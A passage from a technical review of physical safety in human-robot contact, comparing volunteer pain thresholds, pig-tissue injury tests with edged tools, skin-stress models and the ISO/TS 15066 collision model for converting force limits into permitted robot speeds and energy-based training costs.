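The resulting limits for the upper arm and thigh were lower than ISO's and higher than Fraunhofer's. The team attributes the gap between its values and Fraunhofer's mainly to the straps and smaller contact area in the Fraunhofer tests, and says the impactor material and the lack of female volunteers probably contributed. The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder. This matches the Fraunhofer data, in which causing pain took 1.3 to 2.7 times as much force with the foam disc as with the small plunger, depending on the point tested.

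The two trials disagree on whether the upper arm or the thigh is more sensitive. The Korean volunteers tolerated more force on the upper arm than on the thigh, but in the German impact tests with the foam disc, the average threshold was 100 N on the upper arm and 179 N on the thigh. Posture may have contributed, since the Korean volunteers sat for the arm tests and stood for the thigh tests, but neither trial resolves the disagreement. The ranking of body parts by sensitivity is therefore less certain than a table of limits suggests.

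The Korean team also tried to record pressure but gave up. Its film sensor did not cover the whole contact area and was probably too slow to capture the peak, even though the force took about 30 to 40 milliseconds to reach its maximum. Anyone checking a pressure-based cost on a real robot will have the same difficulty.

### How widely people differ

In the Fraunhofer impact tests with the foam disc, pain thresholds ranged from 46 to 584 N on the back of the non-dominant hand and from 10 to 486 N on the forehead. These ranges cover individual readings, so they include some variation within the same person between tests. Even so, most limits are based on data with a similar spread but do not show it.

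Part of the spread comes from a difference between men and women. In 2022 the Fraunhofer researchers published a statistical model of pain onset that accounts for sex. They found a relevant difference at 14 of 24 body locations, counting left and right hands together. For a blunt impact on the breastbone, the model's median threshold is about 56 N for women and 97 N for men. The team proposed a limit of 110 N for this point, based on a workforce that is 70% male. Under the model, about 60% of men and 90% of women would feel pain at that force. Only ten men and ten women took this test, so the percentages are rough, but a single limit clearly protects the two groups unequally.

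### From thresholds to a curve

A list of volunteers' pain thresholds contains more information than a single limit. Plotting the share of volunteers whose threshold is at or below each force gives a staircase that rises from 0 to 100%, with one step for each volunteer. A smooth curve fitted to the staircase estimates the share of people who would feel pain at any force.

Both the Fraunhofer and the Kyung Hee researchers found that a log-logistic curve fitted their data best. It has the form

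$$P(F)=\frac{1}{1+\left(F_{50}/F\right)^{1/\alpha}}$$

where P is the share of people who feel pain at peak force F, F₅₀ is the median threshold, and α describes how much people differ. A small α means that most people have similar thresholds, which makes the curve steep.

Two percentiles are enough to draw an approximate curve. For a blunt impact on the back of the non-dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske give a median of 188 N and a 75th percentile of 253 N. At the 75th percentile, the term (F₅₀/F)^(1/α) has to equal one third, so

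$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(253/188)}{\ln 3}\approx 0.27$$

With these values, 9% of people feel pain at 100 N, 25% at 140 N, 74% at 250 N, and 81% at 280 N, the doubled ISO limit for the hand. If the arm at the table strikes the back of someone's hand with a peak force of 200 N, a randomly chosen adult from this population has about a 56% chance of feeling pain. Slowing the arm until the force falls to 100 N would cut that chance to 9%.

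The curve distinguishes the two impacts, whereas a pass-or-fail limit of 280 N would treat them as equally acceptable. Its units also have a clear meaning, so it is the natural source of a graded cost. It also improves on the car industry's injury probabilities. Those were practically zero at the speeds of ordinary robot arms, but such arms often produce enough force to cause pain.

The curve is least reliable at its ends. On the curve, 0.7% of people feel pain at 50 N, but a sample of 40 volunteers is too small to establish whether the most sensitive 1% feel pain at 50 N or at 30 N. A robot that touches people thousands of times a day would regularly touch people this sensitive. At the other end, the curve rises only from 94% at 400 N to 99% at 600 N, although the risk of injury may grow steeply over that range. Severe contacts need an injury limit as well, because a pain curve doesn't distinguish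 a painful knock from a broken finger.

### Objections to the volunteer data

The volunteers were healthier than the general public. The Magdeburg doctors excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications or distort the results, and the Korean team excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or other chronic diseases. The usual justification for using the limits in factories is that they are meant for working adults. The Fraunhofer team found no significant difference in sensitivity between industrial workers and other people.

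That reply does not help developers of household robots, because they cannot calculate the thresholds of children or frail old people from data on healthy adults. The Kyung Hee team suggests that its thresholds could inform safety guidelines for any machine that works near people, but its sample of 37 young men is too narrow for that.

Another objection is that pain is a personal report, not a physical measurement. DGUV replies that the slow, steady loading in Mainz let each volunteer sense the threshold precisely and reproducibly. Impact tests lack this control because volunteers have to judge each blow after it has happened. The Korean team accepts that people perceive pain differently even after identical instructions. However, a curve of the kind described above is meant to measure those differences. Only inconsistency within one person is an error, and repeated tests reduce it.

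The evidence that pain limits also protect against injury is mixed. The first Fraunhofer tests, on the arms and legs, indicated that pain begins at much lower forces than severe injury, and the insurer settled no claims during the three studies. The Korean team saw reddened skin in two cases and no bruises. But Behrens and Elkmann's pilot study found injuries below the pain threshold and showed that looking at the skin, as both teams did, misses some injuries. Severe injury at these loads is unlikely, but the trials can't exclude small bruises beneath the skin.

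Limited coverage is another weakness. The Fraunhofer tests addressed the earlier lack of impact measurements across the body, but each of the 28 points represents a whole region, and sensitivity can vary over a few centimetres. Some points have very little data. Only ten people, all men, took the impact tests on the chest muscle. Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck limit by multiplying the force limits for the jaw muscle by 1.1, because slow tests in Mainz had shown similar thresholds at the two points.

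The pendulums were also heavier than the 4 kg effective mass of the arm at the table. A lighter mass produces a shorter contact, and in the Fraunhofer data people tolerated more force when contact was brief. The hand curve may therefore overstate the pain from a light arm, which would make a training cost based on it err on the side of caution.

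## Tissue impact experiments and edged tools

The pain limits come from experiments in which volunteers were pressed and struck only with blunt or rounded objects. A screwdriver tip or the rim of a metal sheet touches a far smaller area of skin, so it can cut at a force these limits allow.

The ISO pressure limits are hard to apply to such contacts. A sharp corner has almost no contact area when it first touches the skin, and the area grows as the corner sinks in. The peak pressure therefore depends on how the skin deforms, which is hard to calculate and hard to measure with a film sensor. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) note that the standards' thresholds assume contact areas of at least 1 cm². They add that contact with edges and corners remains possible in real workplaces, because a robot that drives screws or handles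 circuit boards may slip or misplace its tool.

Researchers cannot ethically cut volunteers to find out when a tool breaks the skin. Even bruising them is slow. In the injury study at Fraunhofer IFF (2019), volunteers waited more than seven days between blows, compared with seconds in the pain study. Artificial hands avoid the ethical problem but imitate skin poorly, so researchers often use dead animals, usually pigs. A pig's front foot resembles a human hand, and its dew claws, the small toes above the hooves, have a structure similar to fingers.

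### Free impacts on pig feet

In their pendulum study, Kirschner and colleagues used one pendulum to represent the person and another to represent the robot. The person pendulum carried a pig's foot or dew claw and could swing away when struck. Its effective mass was 2.6 kg in half of the trials, about that of a hand and forearm, and 6.4 kg in the other half, closer to that of a whole arm. The robot pendulum's effective mass ranged from about 3 to 9 kg and its speed from 0.25 to 2 m/s.

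The robot pendulum carried one of three aluminium impactors. The wedge was a straight 90° ridge, like the edge of a box. Despite its name, the "edge" impactor was the pointed corner of a tetrahedron. The sheet was 1.5 mm thick, about the same as a circuit board.

After each of the 720 impacts, the researchers examined the skin by eye and by touch. They looked deeper only if they found a clear cut or felt a change beneath the skin. They discarded six impacts because the skin was already abnormal.

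| Worst injury found | 2.6 kg body mass | 6.4 kg body mass |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 38 | 56 |
| Skin imprint | 156 | 112 |
| Skin cut | 161 | 172 |
| Tendon or bone injury | 5 | 14 |
| Valid impacts | 360 | 354 |

Nearly half of the valid impacts (47%) cut the skin without going deeper. In the 19 most severe cases, the impactor pierced the skin and dented the bone or cut the membrane around it, but no bone broke apart. The team links these injuries to the ends of the dew claws, where thin skin stretches tightly over the bone.

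Cuts were much rarer at lower speeds. The next table gives the share of impacts below each speed that cut the skin. Tendon and bone injuries did not occur below 1 m/s.

| Impactor | Body mass | Up to 2 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Below 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.6 kg | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Wedge | 6.4 kg | 31.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Edge | 2.6 kg | 54.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Edge | 6.4 kg | 62.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
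| Sheet | 2.6 kg | 40.6% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Sheet | 6.4 kg | 39.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

Kirschner and colleagues conclude that injuries are unlikely below 0.5 m/s. That holds for five of the six rows in the table, but the edge impactor still cut the skin in one impact out of six when the body mass was 6.4 kg. The percentages average over all the tested speeds below each cap, so a robot that always moved at the cap would probably cut more often than the table shows.

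The percentages are also not simply the number of cuts divided by the number of impacts. The three rates up to 2 m/s for the lighter body mass average 38%, whereas 161 cuts in 360 impacts is 45%. The team may have averaged over combinations of mass and speed, which would give extra weight to combinations with few tests. The lowest speed is uncertain too, since impacts intended to be at 0.25 m/s averaged 0.34 m/s.

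The wedge and edge impactors cut more often with the 6.4 kg body mass, but the team considers the differences small given how much pig skin varies. The location of the impact mattered more. The wedge and the sheet did less damage to the back of the foot than to the dew claws. If skin imprints are acceptable, a robot that could tell a hand from a finger before contact could in theory move up to eight times as fast when only the back of the hand is at risk.

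The force readings are a less reliable record of these impacts than mass and speed. A sensor error spoiled the readings for the lighter body mass, and readings above 500 N exceeded the sensor's official range. The sensor also took only 300 samples per second, so it could miss the top of a short peak. Mass and speed are also more useful because a robot can calculate both before it touches anyone.

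### Clamped impacts

In the earlier drop tests by the same group, Kirschner and colleagues dropped weighted impactors of the same three shapes onto tissue that could not move away. They struck 117 pig dew claws and 39 chicken drumsticks three times each, with masses of roughly 0.5 to 8 kg and speeds of 0.2 to 2 m/s, then opened the specimens to look for muscle and bone injuries. The weight rested on the tissue after each impact, pressing with a force of 6 to 36 N, but the impact force was 6 to 30 times higher, so the team attributes the injuries to the impact.

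The drumsticks were there because pig skin may be too tough. Slaughterhouses treat it with heat, which toughens it, and it is 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. Chicken skin is only 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick. The choice of animal made a large difference to the average forces:

| Impactor | Dew claw, imprint only | Dew claw, cut | Drumstick, cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 498 N | 1,279 N | 93 N |
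| Edge | 197 N | 496 N | 78 N |
| Sheet | 350 N | 860 N | 94 N |

Cutting the dew claws took 6 to 14 times as much force as cutting the drumsticks. If skin thickness is the main reason, the force needed to cut human skin should fall between the two, but these tests do not show where. A developer who relies on pig data alone may therefore underestimate how easily a tool cuts a person.

Pig bone represents the human hand better than chicken bone, which is hollow and broke too easily. The sheet injured pig dew-claw bones at about 1,000 to 1,800 N. In an older experiment that clamped the fingers of human cadavers in car windows, most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 N, though at least one began at only 291 N.

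Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) cite the drop tests in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* as evidence that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp shapes in clamped contact. Kirschner and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their force data support it. The edge impactor cut dew claws at an average of 496 N, with a standard deviation of 391 N, so some of the cuts probably happened below the doubled ISO hand limit of 280 N. All three impactors cut the drumsticks at average forces well below even the slow-contact limit of 140 N. The standard does not permit sharp contact, so this is not quite a fault in it, but the results show what would happen if a designer applied its limits to sharp tools anyway.

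Low speed does not guarantee safety either. According to Thumm and colleagues, the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 treats blunt contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. In their pendulum paper, Kirschner and colleagues report that the drop tests easily cut clamped tissue at 0.25 m/s and above, and that the masses that left only imprints were mostly below 4 kg. If the arm at the table drove a screwdriver into a trapped hand at 1 m/s, it would very likely cut the hand.

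Thumm and colleagues state that critical skin injuries in free contact required 5 to 20 times the impact speed of those in clamped contact. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the experiments, because the tested speeds in both ranged from about 0.2 to 2 m/s, a factor of only ten. Kirschner and colleagues report only that the masses and speeds that caused injury more than doubled. The energy limits that Thumm and colleagues take from the two studies are 8 to 40 times higher for a free hand than for a clamped one, depending on the tool's shape. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at equal mass those limits allow about 3 to 6 times the speed, which is easier to defend than a factor of 20.

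### Bruises and energy density

Dead tissue has no circulation, so it doesn't reliably show whether a blow would have caused a bruise. Some of the imprints on the pig feet might have been bruises in a living hand. Researchers who study bruising often use energy density, the energy that enters the body divided by the contact area. Forensic scientists regard energy density as a cause of bruising.

The Kyung Hee paper *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* credits Borut Povše's 2010 work and a 2017 study by Fujikawa and colleagues with determining the energy density that can cause internal bleeding. However, Povše's experiment measured pain. According to TechNewsWorld, he programmed a factory robot to hit each volunteer's arm 18 times with a blunt or a sharp tool, and most volunteers rated the pain as mild to moderate. AZoRobotics' *Robots Learning Human Pain Thresholds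 by Thumping Men* reports that the volunteers were six male colleagues. His results relate energy density to pain, so they cannot supply a threshold for bruising.

Tests on live animals provide more direct evidence. Sugiura, Ikarashi and colleagues (2022), in *In vivo impact tests assuming human–robot contact*, dropped an impactor onto anaesthetised pigs to find the conditions that cause bleeding under the skin. Terakado, Nishimoto and Sugiura (2023) reported further tests in *Effect of Impact Loading Conditions on Soft Tissue Bruise Injury*. Slow impacts with high energy caused bleeding in the fatty tissue, and the site of the bleeding changed with the impact conditions. Two blows with the same energy density may therefore injure different layers, which complicates the use of a single threshold.

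Other work also suggests that a single metric is not enough. Fujikawa and Yamada (2024) cite a model by Behrens and colleagues in which the probability of a bruise depends on three variables. *On Peak and Integral Criteria to Assess Physical Contact in Human-Robot-Collaboration (HRC)* (Clever, Byner and colleagues, 2022), from the robot manufacturer ABB, proposes replacing peak force and peak pressure with both energy and power per unit area. Power depends on how quickly the energy arrives, so it would distinguish a sudden blow from a slow one.

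### Skin stress

Researchers at DLR and Korea University approached skin injury through calculation. Park, Haddadin and colleagues, in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, modelled a rounded robot surface, with or without padding, hitting a skull covered by scalp. While the scalp is still compressing, the peak compressive stress is

$$\sigma_c=\frac{3F}{2\pi\delta}\left(\frac{1}{R_r}+\frac{1}{R_s}\right)$$

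where F is the contact force, δ is the depth to which the surfaces press into each other, and R_r and R_s are the radii of the robot's surface and the scalp. A smaller robot radius means a more pointed surface and a higher stress. From this the team derives one quantity for tearing and one for bruising:

$$\sigma_t=\frac{1-2\nu}{3}\,\sigma_c,\qquad e_A=\int_0^{\delta_{\max}}\sigma_c\,d\delta$$

The tensile stress σ_t stretches the skin at the rim of the contact, and ν describes how much the scalp bulges sideways when squeezed (0.42 in the model). The energy density e_A is the stress summed over the depth of compression. The team assumes skin tears at a tensile stress of 1 MPa and bruises at an energy density of 2.52 J/cm².

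If a clamped body part absorbed all 2 J of kinetic energy from the arm at the table, the energy density would reach the bruising threshold of 2.52 J/cm² on a contact area of 0.79 cm², a circle 1 cm across. Any smaller contact area would exceed the threshold. This rough estimate assumes that the energy spreads evenly and that a threshold taken from the literature applies to the clamped body part.

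In the team's simulations of a 10 kg robot hitting a head at 2 m/s, bruising began before tearing. Foam padding prevented both if it was about 15 mm thick and had the right stiffness. Softer foam compressed completely and stopped cushioning the hard surface beneath it, while stiffer foam loaded the skin almost as the bare robot would. At 10 mm, even the best foam prevented tearing but not bruising.

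Stress and energy density have an advantage for training because they change smoothly with mass, speed and curvature. The model's calculated forces also matched published measurements from impacts on cadaver heads up to the moment of fracture. But the formula applies only when the robot's radius is larger than the contact area, which excludes sharp tools. As the radius shrinks towards zero, the calculated stress grows without limit, so the model can be used to rank a screwdriver as worse than a rounded cover, but not to set a safe speed for the screwdriver.

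The model also covers only the head. For the forearm, *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* describes a mechanical arm that moves like a human one when struck and is meant to predict mild bruises and tears. The paper compares the mechanical arm's movement with one volunteer's and tests it with two robots, including DLR's lightweight arm.

### Maps from mass, speed and shape to injury

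No formula predicts injuries from sharp tools, so researchers measure them in experiments. They choose a tool shape, a body part and either free or clamped contact, then strike tissue samples at several combinations of robot mass and speed. They plot the worst injury for each combination on an injury map, with mass on one axis and speed on the other. The designer decides which injuries are acceptable, for example imprints but not cuts, and reads off the highest acceptable speed for each mass. A controller called the safe motion unit uses these maps to limit a robot's speed.

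Kirschner and colleagues tested a screwdriver and a breadboard, a thin board for electronic components. They searched for an arm pose with a low reflected mass and found one that gave 1.50 kg with the screwdriver and 1.92 kg with the breadboard. They then drove each object into dew claws tied to a wooden wall, the screwdriver at 0.1 m/s and the breadboard at 0.2 m/s. Neither object cut the skin, but the screwdriver struck bone 16 times and left 8 imprints, and the breadboard left an imprint on all 13 contacts.

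The trial shows that a map can guide a real robot, but also how much this slows the robot down. At 0.1 m/s, a 30 cm reach takes three seconds, ten times as long as it would for the arm at the table, which moves at 1 m/s. The trial also had too few contacts to establish that the risk is low. If the screwdriver's true cut rate were 17%, 16 contacts would still produce no cuts about 5% of the time.

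The maps themselves are based on even less data. The drop tests used three samples for each combination of conditions, and a combination with a true injury rate of 63% would leave all three uninjured about 5% of the time. The pendulum study had 120 combinations of impactor, robot mass, body mass and speed, with an average of six impacts each, spread over four locations on the foot. Kirschner and colleagues therefore describe both data sets without testing them statistically.

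Such a coarse map would be awkward to use as a training cost. A rate estimated from six impacts can take only seven values, and the map is flat between the tested speeds. Slowing from 0.9 to 0.6 m/s might not change a policy's cost at all, while slowing further to 0.5 m/s might reduce it sharply. Fitting a smooth curve, as the pain researchers did, would remove the steps, but where the data are sparsest, the curve would depend more on its assumed shape than on the measurements. The designer must also decide how many imprints equal one cut.

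Large parts of the body have no map. Covering the 29 Mainz points with three sharp shapes, in both free and clamped contact, would take 174 maps. By this rough count, the two Munich studies provide nine, with three shapes each for clamped fingers, free fingers and the free back of the hand. Their impacts were perpendicular to the skin, so they don't cover a blade sliding along it, and the drop tests provide little information about a sharp tool pressing slowly on a trapped hand.

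Anyone who needs a limit today has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the skin of pig dew claws, and they apply the same clamped limits for sharp tools to every body part they model, from the hand to the face. This may be reasonable for a forearm, but it is much harder to justify for a face, because tests on dew claws provide no evidence about how a screwdriver would injure an eye.

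## Converting a limit into transferred energy and robot speed

To use a force limit, a robot needs it converted into a limit on its motion. The right speed depends on which body part the arm hits and whether that part can recoil. ISO/TS 15066 converts force into speed with a collision model simple enough to solve by hand. The model also gives the transferred energy, which is the share of the collision's kinetic energy stored in the compressed body part. This energy could itself serve as the training cost.

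### Two masses and a spring

The model, which the DLR team used for head impacts, represents the flesh as a spring of stiffness K between the robot's reflected mass M_R and the body part's effective mass M_H. Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation.

At first contact the robot moves at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away until both move at a common speed v\*. At that moment the spring has reached its greatest compression. Conservation of momentum gives the common speed:

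$$M_R\,v=(M_R+M_H)\,v_*$$

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had alone. The spring holds the difference, which is the transferred energy E:

$$E=\tfrac12 M_R v^2-\tfrac12 (M_R+M_H)\,v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\mu\,v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{M_R\,M_H}{M_R+M_H}$$

Here μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A linear spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2K, so every force limit is also an energy limit. Equating the two energies gives the permitted speed:

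$$E_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2K},\qquad v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2E_{\max}}{\mu}}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu K}}$$

The ISO specification derives the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which all the lost kinetic energy goes into deforming or breaking tissue. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not need this assumption. The force peaks at maximum compression, before the body part can bounce off, so a bounce does not change the peak.

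### Permitted speeds for the 4 kg arm

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants for twelve body regions. The effective mass and stiffness are 40 kg and 25 N/mm for the chest, and 0.6 kg and 75 N/mm for the hand. The force limit for impacts is 280 N for both.

For the chest, 280 N corresponds to 1.57 J. The same calculation gives 0.52 J for the hand, but Thumm and colleagues list 0.49 J, which they take from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2. The table uses the lower figure, which reduces the hand speeds by about 3%. The last two columns give the model's predictions if the arm keeps moving at 1 m/s.

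| Contact | Effective body mass | Reduced mass | Energy limit | Permitted speed | Transferred energy at 1 m/s | Peak force at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chest | 40 kg | 3.64 kg | 1.57 J | 0.93 m/s | 1.82 J | 302 N |
| Free hand | 0.6 kg | 0.52 kg | 0.49 J | 1.37 m/s | 0.26 J | 198 N |
| Clamped hand | Infinite | 4 kg | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s | 2.00 J | 548 N |

At 1 m/s the arm slightly exceeds the limit for the chest, exceeds the limit for a clamped hand fourfold, and stays well within the limit for a free hand. A free hand stores only 13% of the arm's 2 J because it is light and quickly moves out of the way. The predicted 198 N would still hurt about half of all people, according to the pain curve for the back of the hand.

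Clamping alone cuts the permitted speed for the hand by a factor of 2.8, since the energy limit is the same in both rows. In general the factor is

$$\frac{v_{\text{free}}}{v_{\text{clamped}}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{M_R}{M_H}}$$

In this model, the permitted speed for a free chest is only 1.05 times that for a chest against a wall, because a 40 kg trunk barely moves when a 4 kg arm hits it. For a free hand, as for the head, extra robot mass soon makes little difference, and even an infinitely heavy robot would be permitted to hit it at 1.28 m/s. If the hand is clamped, the permitted speed keeps falling towards zero as the robot's mass increases.

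A designer may also have to use the slow-contact (quasi-static) limit of 140 N for a trapped hand, which halves the speed again to about 0.25 m/s. The specification is unclear about when this limit applies. In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that one passage defines quasi-static contact by the trapped body part, while another also requires the pressure to last. A robot that traps a hand and backs off within half a second meets only the first definition. The paper sets out five ways to assess such a contact. The three that rely on the collision model permitted speeds of 0.40, 0.55 and 1.29 m/s for a Franka Emika Panda, a widely used research arm.

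### Reflected mass and the standard's shortcut

The arm at the table has a reflected mass of 4 kg only in one pose and one direction. Oussama Khatib's formula gives the value for any other:

$$M_R(q,u)=\Big[u^{\top}J(q)\,B(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\top}u\Big]^{-1}$$

Here q is the list of joint angles and u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of contact. The inertia matrix B describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration, and the Jacobian J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point.

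The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Suppose a force of 1 N pushes on the arm along u. Jᵀ converts that force into joint torques, B⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, and J converts those into an acceleration of the contact point. uᵀ then picks out the part of that acceleration along u. The bracket is therefore the acceleration along u per newton, and its inverse is a mass.

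The effective mass of a uniform 6 kg rod, hinged at one end like a door, depends on where and in which direction a person pushes it. It is 2 kg for a sideways push at the free end and 8 kg for a sideways push halfway along. For a push along the rod towards the hinge, it is infinite because the hinge does not give way. A nearly outstretched robot arm behaves similarly when something pushes on its tip towards the shoulder.

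Instead of this calculation, the ISO shortcut adds the mass of the payload, including the tool and workpiece, to half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The result doesn't depend on pose, direction or contact point. It is 3 kg for every push on the rod, which is too high for a sideways push at the tip and too low for the other two.

Published comparisons on real robots consistently show that the shortcut is wrong. Kirschner and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 5.54 kg for the Panda with the shortcut and 2.9 kg with Khatib's formula. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, also warn of large overestimates. An overestimate only makes the robot slower than necessary, but Zanella and colleagues point out that the shortcut can also underestimate the mass. In poses where it does, it permits too high a speed.

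The size of the effect depends on the body part. DLR's lightweight arm weighs 14 kg in total, so the shortcut would give at most 7 kg instead of 4 kg. That would lower the permitted speed from 0.93 to 0.73 m/s for the chest and from 0.49 to 0.37 m/s for the clamped hand. The speed for the free hand would fall only from 1.37 to 1.33 m/s, because the hand's small mass mostly determines the reduced mass.

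The contact point may also be anywhere on the arm, and an elbow usually moves more slowly than a gripper. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) therefore estimate the collision force separately for each link, from its effective mass and speed, and let the robot continue where the force would stay within the limit. A simulator can make the same calculation during training because it already has the joint angles and link masses. The result is less certain on a real robot, since the payload may vary and the inertia model may contain errors.

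Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. They put this lower effective mass into the ISO formula to justify a higher speed. The approach worked in their simulations, but it is doubtful for hard impacts. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/K), which is about 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 11 for the clamped one. The DLR crash tests showed that motors can do little in so short a time. Choosing a pose with a low reflected mass is safer because the benefit does not depend on the motors' reaction.

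### Errors in the model's assumptions

The linear spring model probably makes the permitted speed too high. Flesh usually stiffens as it compresses, so it stores less energy than a linear spring that reaches the same force at the same depth. If force grew with the square of depth, the stored energy would be a third lower and the permitted speed 18% lower. The model also leaves out padding on the robot, which softens the contact, and this omission makes the permitted speed too low.

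Real tissue also dissipates energy. Ignoring this usually makes the model's estimates cautious, because adding a damper beside the spring lowers the peak force by up to about a fifth. Very strong damping raises the peak force, however, because a damper resists most at first contact, when the speed is greatest.

Assuming a single contact direction can overstate or understate the harm. A glancing blow transfers less energy than a direct one, so using the arm's full speed gives too high an estimate. But the model has no sideways force, so it leaves out the harm from a tool that scrapes or slices across the skin. A robot can also rarely predict the direction of contact. Thumm and colleagues criticize earlier safety methods for assuming a known contact direction, and add that averaging the reflected mass over all directions cannot guarantee safety in the worst direction.

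The most optimistic assumption is that the person is at rest. The transferred energy depends on the closing speed, and the machine-safety standard that Thumm and colleagues use puts the speed of an approaching body part at up to 1.6 m/s. If a hand moves that fast towards the arm at the table, the closing speed is 2.6 m/s and the hand absorbs 1.76 J, more than three times its limit. Even a stationary arm would transfer 0.67 J, still above the limit, if it recoiled like a free 4 kg mass. Thumm and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people do not move into a harmful contact. A training cost based on closing speed would penalize the policy for such collisions, which it could prevent only by keeping the arm away from people.

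The effective body mass introduces another error, especially for the hand. The ISO value of 0.6 kg describes a hand that moves largely independently of the forearm. If the wrist is stiff and the forearm moves too, the effective mass rises to about 2.6 kg and the permitted speed falls from 1.37 to 0.79 m/s. The specification's values for legs are more conservative. It assigns the thigh 75 kg, the mass of a whole person, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away.

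Kirschner and colleagues tested the combined effect of these errors for a trapped hand by driving four commercial robots into a measuring device as stiff as a hand. For the Panda, they used the reflected mass and a speed of 0.55 m/s, which should have kept the force within 280 N. The device recorded 413 N near the centre of the robot's working area and 347 N further out. The shortcut mass gave lower speed limits of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s, at which the four robots produced 289 to 427 N near the centre and 228 to 292 N further out.

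The more accurate mass led to a larger violation because it permitted a higher speed while the model's other errors remained. Kirschner and colleagues attribute the gap to factors the model leaves out, such as the robot's sensitivity to contact, its braking distance and its controller's reaction. For such contacts, they recommend measured maps of force against speed instead of the formula.

They also report that the model mostly overestimated forces on the back, but this finding is doubtful. They compared their measurements with a limit of 420 N, for which the formula lets the Panda move at about 1.0 m/s. Their table lists speeds of only 0.40 to 0.63 m/s, which alone would explain why the forces were below 420 N.

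### Lost speed and lost safety

Designers often respond to uncertainty by assuming the worst. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this reduces the permitted speed of a Panda without a tool. They computed the arm's reflected mass in 20 directions at points 5 cm apart throughout its working area, with the end of the arm facing down. Their baseline is the average permitted speed for a free contact with a known body part. The table shows how much of that speed remains under more cautious assumptions.

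| Body region | Baseline speed | Shortcut mass | Possible clamping | Both | Both, and any contact may be with the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Lower arm and wrist | 1.69 m/s | 78% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |

The percentages are more useful than the speeds. The hand speed corresponds to an impact limit of about 400 N instead of 280 N, and the chest speed is also slightly too high for the ISO force limit. The force limit cancels out of the first three percentage columns, which depend only on the masses and on whether the limit doubles for impacts. The clamping column combines an infinite body mass with the undoubled limit, so the hand loses more than the factor of 2.8 calculated for the 4 kg arm. The face loses little because its limit never doubles.

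The last column shows how much not knowing what the robot might hit limits its speed. A robot that must treat every contact as a possible clamped face may move at only 0.10 m/s, so one that could reliably recognise a free hand or chest could move more than ten times as fast. But if the 4 kg arm mistook a face for a chest and hit it at 0.93 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 370 N, nearly six times the face limit.

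Ignoring clamping can make the permitted speed too high to be safe. If a designer applies the slow-contact limit of 140 N to a hand but leaves the hand's effective mass at 0.6 kg, the formula gives a speed limit of about 0.7 m/s for the 4 kg arm. If a table holds the hand in place, the predicted force at that speed is about 390 N. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the ISO approach may underestimate the risk of clamping, particularly for the neck, hands and arms, which have small effective masses.

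### Energy as a common measure

Transferred energy combines the arm's mass, its speed and the body part's freedom to move in one number. It ranks the three contacts at 1 m/s, whereas kinetic energy is 2 J for all of them. It also grows smoothly with the square of speed, so even a small reduction in speed lowers it. A simulator can compute it just before contact, without reproducing a force peak that lasts a few milliseconds. Kirschner and colleagues similarly argue that, for robots in general, force and pressure are hard to predict and control because they depend on the particular combination of robot and person.

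Energy also helps when the contact direction is unknown. For every contact point and direction,

$$\tfrac12\,\mu\,v_u^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,M_R(q,u)\,v_u^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\dot q^{\top}B(q)\,\dot q$$

where v_u is the robot's speed along u and q̇ is the list of joint speeds. The right-hand side is the kinetic energy of the whole arm. Keeping it below a body part's energy limit therefore covers every possible blow by that arm to a person at rest, including clamped ones, as far as the energy of motion is concerned. The hinged rod illustrates the relation. When its tip moves at 1 m/s, the 2 kg felt there carries 1 J. The midpoint moves at half the speed, and the 8 kg felt there also carries 1 J.

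Thumm and colleagues used kinetic energy in this way, counting the joints up to the link that makes contact. In tests of clamped contact with five body parts and four tool shapes, no measured force exceeded the limit they had set. Kirschner and colleagues had worse results with the speed formula, but the two teams used different robots and controllers.

The whole-arm bound can be very cautious. Several controllers that cap energy at run time, including the one by Benzi and colleagues, compare the robot's full kinetic energy with the energy a body part may store. Zanella and colleagues note that this treats every contact as clamped. For a free hand, the bound would limit the 4 kg arm to 0.49 m/s instead of 1.37 m/s. Using a published energy limit therefore requires knowing whether it applies to kinetic or transferred energy.

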